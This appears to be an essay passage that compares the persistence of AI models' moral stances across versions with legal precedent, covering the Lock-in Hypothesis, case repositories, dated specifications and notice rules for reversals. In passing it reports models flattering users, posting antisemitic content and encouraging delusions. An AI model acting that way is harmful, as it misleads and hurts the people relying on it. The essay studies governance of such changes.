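A moral lead can outlast the ruling or the model that began it. In *Dobbs*, Justice Thomas wrote separately that the Court should reconsider *Obergefell*, its same-sex marriage ruling. Within six months Congress passed the Respect for Marriage Act, which President Biden signed in December 2022. The Act requires the federal government to recognise marriages valid in the state where they took place, and requires every state to recognise same-sex and interracial marriages from other states.

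The Act does not require a state to marry same-sex couples. If the Court overruled *Obergefell*, some states might stop issuing them licences, and couples there would have to travel to marry. Their home state would still have to treat them as married. Five justices could end the constitutional right, while repealing the Act would normally take both houses of Congress and the president. *Obergefell* had lasted seven years when Congress passed the Act, long enough for hundreds of thousands of couples to marry and for many politicians to change their position.

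A model's stance could enter the law in the same way if the model persuaded enough voters or legislators. A ban on cages for hens, for example, would stay in force whatever stance the next version took on factory farming. But the model would have to persuade them before its stance changed, and the stance would have no legal force until it became law.

A moral lead can also last through people who have changed their minds. A teacher or legislator can keep repeating an argument long after the model version she got it from has been retired. There may not be many such people, since conversations with AI models changed people's policy opinions but most of the change faded within months.

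A developer's standing policy can link one version to the next more directly. If a company's model specification included an instruction to take animal suffering seriously, every new version would start from it. The instruction would work more like a statute than a precedent, because the company would train its models on the current text and could rewrite it without having to explain why an earlier model's answers no longer counted.

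Later models can also learn from an earlier model's answers, because users post them online, journalists quote them, and developers reuse conversations as training examples. GPT-3.5's habit of declining to take sides may have spread to other models this way. However, training text also includes people's reactions to those answers. Coverage of Grok's antisemitic posts contains far more condemnation than praise, so when a model's stance causes a scandal, later models may learn the opposite stance.

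Some old models remain available. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights, and it still offers Claude Opus 3 to paying subscribers after retiring it. It has not promised to keep other retired models available. Opus 3 can still give its old answers, but it no longer leads many people if most of them now use its successors.

### Durable mistakes

Precedent can also preserve a court's mistakes for a long time. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the Supreme Court upheld a Louisiana law that required railways to carry Black and white passengers in separate carriages. The decision allowed states to segregate as long as they provided facilities that were supposedly equal. It stood for 58 years, until the Court ruled in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) that segregated public schools were unconstitutional.

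It is less clear how much of this delay stare decisis caused. Southern legislatures wanted segregation and would have kept it without the Court's encouragement. For much of the period, most justices probably agreed with *Plessy* and would have upheld it anyway. The clearest sign that they were deferring to it came only in 1950, when the Court in *Sweatt v. Painter* ordered the University of Texas to admit a Black law student because the separate school the state offered him was inferior, but declined to reconsider *Plessy*. Deference to precedent may therefore explain a few years of the delay better than all 58. *Plessy* had also helped segregation spread by assuring states that they could build separate school systems without violating the Constitution.

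*Brown* can support either side of the argument. The Court could take this moral lead only because it had the power to overrule itself. If its own precedents had bound it, as the House of Lords' did until 1966, it would have had to wait for legislation. But *Brown* also needed to last. Southern officials resisted it so effectively that in 1964 only about 1% of Black pupils in the former Confederate states attended school with white pupils. Desegregation sped up after Congress passed the Civil Rights Act that year, which let the government sue school districts and withhold federal money from them. If a new majority had overruled *Brown* after five years, the decision would have changed very few schools.

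The value of durability therefore depends on the stances it preserves. If six of ten moral leads are right and four are wrong, then at the invented rates above, about 5.7 of the right ones and 3.8 of the wrong ones would survive for five years as court rulings. As a model's stances, only about 1.2 and 0.8 would survive unbroken. If a mistake does as much harm as a correct lead does good, the court does more net good than the model. If a mistake does twice as much harm, both do net harm, and the court does far more.

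A model that drops stances at random loses its good ones as fast as its bad ones. Frequent retraining is an advantage only if developers use it to correct mistakes, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, faster than any court could have moved. Easy revision also lets developers correct mistakes that people recognise only later. Most white Americans in 1896 did not think segregation was wrong, and people today may be equally wrong about something else. If AI models kept today's moral views for 58 years while hundreds of millions of people consulted them, they might make those views harder to abandon.

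### Lock-in despite new versions

New versions might not prevent this. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that models and their users can reinforce each other's beliefs from one version to the next. Developers train models partly on what people write and prefer, and the models repeat people's beliefs back to them. Users take this as independent confirmation and become more confident, and the next version learns from them. In the paper, *lock-in* means that a set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives dwindle or disappear.

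They express the idea in a mathematical model in which one AI system and a group of people all try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy measurements and also consults the AI, which combines everybody's beliefs. She doesn't realise that its answer already includes her belief, so she counts the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from her inflated confidence and passes it on to everyone else.

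The outcome depends on the product of three numbers: the number of people, the weight the AI gives each person's belief, and the weight each person gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means as much as one's own belief. If the product is 1 or less, the group eventually finds the right answer. If it is above 1, the double-counting compounds, and the group is certain not to settle on the truth. With 100 people and both weights at 0.1, the product is exactly 1. If both weights rise to 0.2, it is 4. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give less weight to each opinion in a larger group, so millions of users don't guarantee lock-in. Fact-checking and other outside sources of knowledge also work against it.

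Moral questions fit this model imperfectly. Nobody can take a noisy measurement of whether eating meat is wrong, and people who agree about it may have good reasons. But the double-counting could happen with moral beliefs too. A user whose opinions helped train an AI model should not become more certain of them just because the model's answers match them.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process in ordinary language. A small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played one hundred people and an authority that they repeatedly consulted. The authority summarised their own beliefs back to them. They discussed four topics, including whether population decline would benefit younger generations, and the group ended up close to one extreme on every topic. The people were told how far to trust the authority and received no new evidence, so the result shows how lock-in could happen but not how likely it is.

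For evidence from real users, they used WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations spanning a year. They extracted the concepts users mentioned and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. They then scored the diversity of concepts related to morality, politics or religion from 0 (all identical) to 1 (all unrelated). At each of the three version changes they could test, the trend in diversity turned downward on their main measure. An analysis of the most active users also pointed towards less diversity on all six measures, though only two results were statistically significant.

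Other results were mixed. Over the whole year, the diversity of these value-laden concepts fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why diversity dropped after new versions. Their measure also records which subjects people raise, not what they think about them, so two users who argue for and against abortion may mention much the same concepts.

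If Qiu and colleagues are right, each release repeats the feedback loop, which would be bad for most moral leads. A model that condemned factory farming would talk mainly to people who eat meat. If their ratings helped to train the next version, that version would probably be milder, and users would hear the majority's view back from the model with added authority.

Kirgis compared 21 models and found that newer and larger ones rated moral violations less like the American public did, which fits poorly with this prediction. Both could still be true if users of AI models differ from the public, or if developers' training choices affect models more than what the models learn from users. In either case, a model could keep its lead over the public and still reinforce the views of a narrower group.

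### Do new versions bring new values?

The 21% figure depends on every stance having the same 90% chance of surviving each release. Suppose instead that 80 of a model's 100 stances are safe, because the training text and the developer's sample answers support them at every release, and that the other 20 each have a 50% chance of surviving a release. The first new version would still lose 10 stances on average. After 15 releases, however, the 80 safe stances would remain and the other 20 would almost certainly all have broken at some point, so the survival rate would be 80% instead of 21%.

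A researcher who studied one update would find the same loss of 10 stances in both cases. Most studies compare only two or three versions, so they can't show which case is closer to the truth. They find large changes on some questions and continuity on others, which fits the uneven case better. In that case, versions would be replaced much faster than their values change.

A moral lead could be among the safe stances or the fragile ones. It goes against much of the text that models learn from, and it may annoy customers, which would give the developer a motive to soften it. But if it follows from something general in a model's training, such as a strong concern about harm, the developer might have to change a great deal to remove it.

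Many users also skip versions. In August 2026 OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5, but by November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. A business that moved straight from GPT-5 to GPT-6.1 would skip seven numbered generations. If a stance had disappeared in GPT-5.4 and returned in GPT-6, that business would not have noticed, while a user who always had the newest model would have seen two reversals.

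Developers may also find some values harder to change in future. *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025), which has a similar name to Qiu and colleagues' work but concerns the models themselves, proposes that a model's traits consolidate as it becomes more capable. It predicts that, beyond a certain point, reversing a consolidated preference will take more and more training, and that later models may inherit such traits. Researchers could test the first prediction by measuring how much training it takes to reverse a model's refusal at successive stages of its development. There are no results for these predictions yet. If they are correct, a developer that releases a new version every month could still need a lot of training to remove an old moral mistake.

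## Ways to give AI models' stances some of the stability of precedent

Some values may already pass from one AI model to the next through training, so models might have a kind of precedent that nobody designed. The legal scholar Nicholas Caputo, in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025), argues that training data does for a model what precedent does for a judge. A model extends patterns in the text it learned from, much as a judge extends patterns in earlier decisions to the facts of a new dispute. Fine-tuning on selected examples then works like the few precedents on the exact point in dispute, because it gives one part of that text more weight.

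### Training data binds the model but not its developer

Training data binds a model much as precedent binds a judge, and perhaps more tightly, because the model can't choose to set the data aside. But a judge who dislikes a precedent can't remove it from the law reports, while a developer chooses the training data and no rule requires it to keep an earlier answer. Suppose 300 of a developer's 40,000 sample answers condemn factory farming, and food companies complain. The developer can delete those 300 before it trains the next version, which will then never learn from them.

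In a footnote, Caputo quotes the legal scholar P. S. Atiyah, who wrote that a system of precedent "constrains judges in some cases to follow decisions they do not agree with". Nothing similar constrains an AI developer that disagrees with its model's earlier stances.

Training data also has no hierarchy of authority like the one in law, where one Supreme Court ruling outweighs a thousand contrary opinions from lower courts. Caputo calls models majoritarian because the most common view on a subject in their data tends to shape their answers. A view that leads moral opinion starts as a minority view, so training on the data alone will usually steer a model away from it.

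Caputo wants to give vague principles such as fairness a definite meaning and to stop minority views from disappearing. He is not trying to explain how a stance could survive from one version of a model to the next, but some of the methods he discusses could serve that purpose too.

### Case repositories

A *case repository* is a collection of questions that people might ask an AI model, together with judgments about which kinds of answer are acceptable. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, propose building one in four steps, which they illustrate with legal advice:

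1. They collect "seed" cases. They began with 33, many of them from a Reddit forum where people ask for legal help. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data asks what legal strategy to adopt.
2. Experts identify the facts that matter. In six online workshops, 20 legal experts considered five types of response, from a warning that the question broke the rules to a detailed answer citing particular laws. They explained what affected their choice, such as whether children play the games.
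3. A language model writes variations. GPT-4 produced one version of the case in which advertisers collect no data, one in which they collect it separately, and one in which they share it with the company.
4. Members of the public rate each type of response from 1 to 5 for appropriateness and possible harm, and correct cases that make no sense.

Feng and colleagues expect some cases to make poor precedents. A case gives a model little guidance if raters hardly care about the outcome or if it leaves out an important fact.

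The repository adds stability mainly because it exists outside the model, so the cases would remain when a provider replaced the model. The provider could have software find the stored cases closest to a user's question and show them to whichever model is answering. Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang, who also worked on the repository proposal, have tested a related method called *case law grounding*, which Caputo cites. It uses past decisions to guide new ones, whether a person or a language model is deciding.

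A repository still doesn't settle what its cases imply. Suppose it contains a judgment that a model may call it wrong to keep hens in small cages, and a user asks about crowded fish farms. Both practices confine animals, but the species differ. One version of the model might treat the confinement as decisive and condemn fish farming, while the next might treat the species as decisive and decline to judge. Caputo draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that any two cases resemble each other in countless ways, so reasoning by analogy needs some view of which resemblances matter. Experts can choose which ones matter, but this narrows the range of views in the repository. Adding cases until they cover nearly every possibility would take far too much work.

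Caputo suggests letting members of the public start from principles they choose. A language model would generate borderline applications of each principle, and people would accept or reject them and give reasons. People with different principles would sometimes agree on the answer. For example, one participant might object to a pig farm because the animals suffer and another because it pollutes a river, and both might accept that a model should criticise it. Sunstein calls this an *incompletely theorised agreement*. A stance with several justifications might last longer, because it could survive one of them losing support.

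Public ratings create a particular difficulty for moral leads. If the public decides which answers are acceptable, the repository will tend to hold the model to what most people already think. The model's stance would become steadier but would no longer be ahead of public opinion. A developer could have moral philosophers judge the cases instead, but they also disagree about eating meat, and few people have agreed to let them decide.

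Storing a judgment does not oblige anyone to follow it. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo, 2024) includes how much weight past decisions should carry among the questions that designers would still have to settle. Until they do, a developer can delete an inconvenient case as easily as they can delete a sample answer.

A modest rule would be enough to make the repository useful. Before releasing a new version, the developer would have to address every case where the model's usual answer disagrees with the recorded judgment, either by retraining the model or by publicly overruling the judgment and explaining why. If the repository contained 400 judged cases about animals and the new version agreed with 368, the developer would have to address the other 32. The rule would let the developer change its mind about any of them while ensuring that it noticed each change.

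### Borrowing stability from the law itself

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) treats case repositories as part of a wider field, *legal alignment*, which uses legal rules, methods and concepts in designing AI systems. A more direct approach in this field is to design a model to comply with the law as a person would have to. Legislatures and courts usually change the law in public, so a model that followed it would share some of the law's stability.

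Legal alignment is limited because much of morality lies outside the law. Factory farming is legal in most places, so the law alone would give a model no reason to condemn it. Laws also differ between countries, so the developer would have to decide whether the model should follow the law of the user's location or the developer's. Kolt and colleagues themselves describe legal alignment as a lower bound that should complement other approaches. It could help keep a model's refusal to assist with fraud stable across versions, but it does much less for a stance that the law does not yet support.

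### Specifications with dated revisions

A model specification can carry the same principles from one model version to the next, but the developer is free to rewrite it. Courts say they generally follow their earlier decisions, whereas OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its Model Spec, reproduced in Naftiko's *OpenAI Model Spec*, that the text would be "continuously updated", like its models.

OpenAI has kept its word. It announced four revisions between September 2025 and August 2026 in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects the same announcements, includes another from October 2026:

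- *12 September 2025*: principles for models that take actions on a user's behalf, and a revised ranking of whose instructions come first.
- *27 October 2025*: guidance on users who show signs of delusion or mania, and on emotional reliance.
- *18 December 2025*: principles for users aged 13 to 17.
- *18 August 2026*: guidance on false premises, and the removal of advice written for models that could not reason before answering.
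- *29 October 2026*: a reorganisation around five values, changes to some default behaviours, and the removal of most detailed guidance on style.

Revisions came about 100 days apart on average. OpenAI dates its editions, so readers can compare them and see which words changed. None of the five announcements mentions a stance on a contested moral question such as abortion or eating meat. In the latest announcement, OpenAI reports that it adjusted some defaults but leaves the details and reasons to a separate blog post.

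Readers also can't tell from publication dates when a model's answers changed. OpenAI updated GPT-5 on 3 October 2025 to respond better to people in distress, and published its expanded guidance on mental health 24 days later. The company may have drafted the guidance before the update, but users encountered the new behaviour before they could read the guidance.

A model's interpretation of a specification can also change while the text stays the same. Caputo quotes Constitutional AI researchers, who work on Anthropic's method of training models on written principles. They acknowledged that telling a model to do what is good for humanity leaves the interpretation to the model, and that the interpretation probably depends on its pretraining data. If so, a developer could keep the exact wording of an instruction to take animal suffering seriously and still get a different answer about factory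 farming after pretraining a model on new text. Judged cases would help because they record what the developer took the instruction to mean.

Anthropic also expects to revise its constitution. The version it published in January 2026, much longer than the 2023 one, explains the reasons for its principles and acknowledges that parts of it will probably look mistaken in hindsight. Published reasons make a later reversal easier to judge, because readers can check whether the old reasons still apply.

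A developer could make its governing text more stable by making some principles harder to amend. Caputo recommends placing a few at a higher, constitutional level, so that they guide the model when lesser principles conflict. OpenAI already ranks some rules so that users and businesses cannot override them, but it can still rewrite those rules itself. To bind itself even slightly, it would need something like a promise to publish any change to them 90 days in advance. It might also consult the public first. OpenAI has run pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules. It used some of what it learned, but admitted that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

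### Notice, snapshots and preserved weights

A provider can leave an old model available to people who relied on it instead of holding its newest model to the old stance. Anthropic gives software developers at least 60 days' notice before withdrawing a model, and OpenAI usually gives them three or six months. OpenAI has been less consistent with ChatGPT users. In 2026 it gave them about two weeks' notice before removing GPT-4o, and then in May it gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days' for o3.

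These differences matter to someone like the teacher with the ten-week ethics course. If the provider gave 90 days' notice on the first day of term, she could finish the course with the old model. With 30 days' notice, she would lose it with more than half of her lessons still to teach. Notice also helps only if she can choose to keep using the old version. When OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models, so a user could have received two moral stances in the same conversation.

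A long-lived snapshot gives the teacher more time, but the provider has to keep computers running for a shrinking number of users, and the old version keeps its faults as well as its stance. A snapshot that flatters people or encourages delusions can do harm for as long as it is available.

Preserving a model's weights is cheaper, and Anthropic has committed to doing so for its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Stored weights don't help the teacher unless somebody runs the model, but they could help researchers, who can no longer test most retired closed models. If Anthropic let researchers put a few hundred questions to a stored model, they could still compare its stance with its successor's years later.

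All these measures protect people who have already relied on a version, but they do little to preserve a moral lead once most users have moved to the next version.

### The rule for US agencies that reverse a policy

US federal agencies resemble AI developers more than courts do. Agencies issue detailed policies, learn from experience and often change policy after an election. They have no duty of stare decisis, but they must explain their decisions.

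The Supreme Court set out the modern rule for agencies that change policy in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). For years the Federal Communications Commission had not punished broadcasters for an isolated swear word. In 2004 it changed that policy, and it later applied the new one to two live award shows on Fox. The Court held that the Commission had to show that it knew it was changing position and give good reasons for the new policy, but did not have to prove that the new policy was better than the old one. It would need a more detailed explanation if its new factual findings contradicted its earlier ones, or if people had seriously relied on the old policy.

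The Commission had met this standard, but in 2012 the Court threw out its findings against the broadcasters because the Commission had not given them fair notice before the programmes aired. An agency can therefore be entitled to a new policy and still treat people unfairly by applying it to what they did under the old one.

The duty to explain a change can affect whether courts defer to it. In *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016), the Court refused to defer to a new Labor Department rule on overtime pay at car dealerships. The department had given almost no reason for abandoning its earlier, opposite position, which dealers had relied on for decades when arranging wages.

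In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), the Court emphasised that the first question is whether the agency changed its policy at all. The Food and Drug Administration had refused to authorise some flavoured e-cigarette liquids, and the makers complained that it had changed its position on the scientific evidence they needed. The Court disagreed, largely because the agency's earlier guidance had not committed it to accepting any particular kind of study. A developer could escape the rule in the same way. If its specification had only ever required "thoughtful" answers about animals, the developer could claim that both condemning factory farming and declining to judge it were consistent with its policy.

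To prevent this, the notice would have to describe the model's actual answers as well as the policy behind them. An imaginary notice for one changed stance might read:

> From 1 March, our new model will decline to judge factory farming more often than the previous version did. We asked both versions about factory farming in 30 wordings, 20 times each. The old version condemned it in 72% of its answers and declined to judge it in 24%. The new version condemned it in 31% and declined in 65%. We made this change because we now want the model to set out the main arguments on questions that divide the public, and we have no new evidence about how animals are treated. Some schools and publishers have based materials on the old answers, so the old version will remain available until 31 August.

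In the notice, the company acknowledges the change, gives a reason for it and takes account of reliance, which are the three things the agency rule requires. The notice also helps readers tell whether the company has corrected a mistake. Because the company had no new evidence about animals, readers can see that the change concerns how a model should treat disagreement and gives them no new reason to think factory farming is acceptable.

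The rule is harder to apply to an AI developer than to an agency, partly because officials normally know when they have reversed a policy, while a developer may change a stance by accident. In January 2026 OpenAI reduced the time GPT-5.2 spent reasoning in two settings and unintentionally reduced it in a third. It corrected the mistake 25 days later, on 4 February. A developer can't give notice of a change it hasn't detected, so it would also have to test a fixed set of moral questions before each release. It might publish a notice whenever the answers to one of them moved by more than ten percentage points, which would make it very important who chose the questions.

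Agencies also follow the rule because people can take them to court. Nobody can sue a developer just for failing to explain its model's new view of factory farming. Outsiders could repeat the published test and complain if the figures were wrong, but otherwise the company would follow the rule only if it chose to.

### Why bodies other than courts keep to past decisions

Oren Tamir's *Political Stare Decisis* (2021) finds that politicians and officials sometimes stick to past decisions even when no court makes them. Many people still treat President Franklin Roosevelt's failed attempt to add justices to the Supreme Court in 1937 as a precedent against changing the Court's size. US presidents once took a custom against leaving the country so seriously that they met their Mexican counterparts halfway across a bridge over the Rio Grande.

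Tamir gives two explanations for this behaviour. A past event can reveal that others will punish certain conduct, or that several parties benefit from an arrangement and would lose it if one of them defected. An institution can also develop a general expectation that its members respect past decisions, even ones they think wrong. He expects that habit to be stronger where people deal with each other repeatedly, staff have long careers, in-house lawyers have influence, and the public cares about fair dealing. He also expects it to be stronger for procedure than for substance.

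AI companies meet some of these conditions. They need repeat business from firms that build on their models, and the protest over GPT-4o showed that users may punish an abrupt withdrawal. But companies compete to release better models, and a new head of research may want to depart from a predecessor's choices. On Tamir's account, companies should find it easier to keep a notice period than a stance on factory farming, because a notice period is procedural and leaves them free to change the substance.

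OpenAI's record offers some support for this. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT abruptly in August 2025, but in 2026 it gave notice before retiring that model, GPT-4.5 and o3. Tamir argues that political precedents often emerge through repetition like this, whereas a court can set one in a single decision. But the practice isn't firmly established yet. The announcement of GPT-5.5's retirement from ChatGPT, as recorded by Releasebot in October 2026, mentioned no notice period, though OpenAI may have warned users elsewhere.

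Political precedents are also easy to abandon. Officials don't have to overrule them or explain why they no longer apply, and people may forget a practice that nobody has followed for a while. In 2016 Mitch McConnell, the Senate's Republican leader, refused a hearing to President Obama's Supreme Court nominee, claiming a precedent against filling a seat in a president's final year. In 2020 he helped President Trump fill a seat in the last year of Trump's term. An AI company's custom of giving notice could end just as suddenly, so a written commitment with dates would be safer than a reputation for good behaviour.

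Tamir finds, however, that some political precedents are harder to change than judicial ones because officials can no longer imagine an alternative. After Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938, the lesson that appeasement never works became so fixed that later leaders applied it even where a concession might have helped. Similarly, a developer that suffered an early scandal because its model gave moral opinions might keep training models to avoid them long after the original reason had gone.

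### Which proposals survive the case for free revision?

One objection to all these proposals is that developers should stay free to revise their models, because safety faults need quick repair. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new snapshot of its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. The update was meant only to improve the length of the model's answers. A rule requiring a hearing or a 90-day wait before the withdrawal would have kept the faulty version in use.

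The technology is also young. By August 2026 OpenAI was deleting guidance from its specification because that guidance concerned models that could not reason before answering. If developers had given early models' moral answers the force of precedent, today's models might be bound by positions that came from weak reasoning or from whichever sample answers were available. Courts, unlike AI companies, have recognised authority to set rules for the public. Kolt and colleagues object that companies often choose their models' principles opaquely and with too little public scrutiny, so making those choices permanent would give private decisions even more power.

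This argument is very strong against a rule that a new version must keep its predecessor's stance. Such a rule would preserve errors, and it would delay urgent repairs unless it had a broad exception for safety. With that exception, a developer could present almost any change as a safety measure.

The argument is much weaker against the duty to explain. A developer can fix a dangerous fault first and explain the change within days, as happened with the flattering GPT-4o. The duty also suits a young technology because it lets a stance change as often as the reasons for it do. Writing 20 careful notices for each release would take time, but a company that spends months training a model can spare that time. The argument is also weak against dated specifications, for similar reasons, provided that the developer publishes an explanation of each revision.

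A case repository works as a test of new model versions but not as a set of binding rules. If a new version disagrees with the judgments in 32 of 400 cases, the developer learns something important, whether or not it decides to change the model. Requiring every version to match all 400 would lock in whatever the experts and raters of 2023 happened to think.

Commitments to keep snapshots available for a long time and to give notice before retiring a model need an exception for dangerous models. OpenAI's policy for software developers already has one. Storing a model's weights hardly restricts an AI developer, because the stored model does nothing until somebody runs it.

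Stare decisis gives judges a reason to follow a precedent they think is wrong, but none of the surviving measures gives developers a similar reason to keep a stance they now think is wrong. Such a commitment may still make sense in contracts with customers who need a stable standard more than the best one. For example, the forum that uses a model to identify cruel posts could pay for a two-year guarantee that every new version will match 95% of the current version's judgments on 1,000 sample posts. The provider would have to keep to the old standard for the forum even if its researchers now preferred another, but it could keep changing the model for everyone else.
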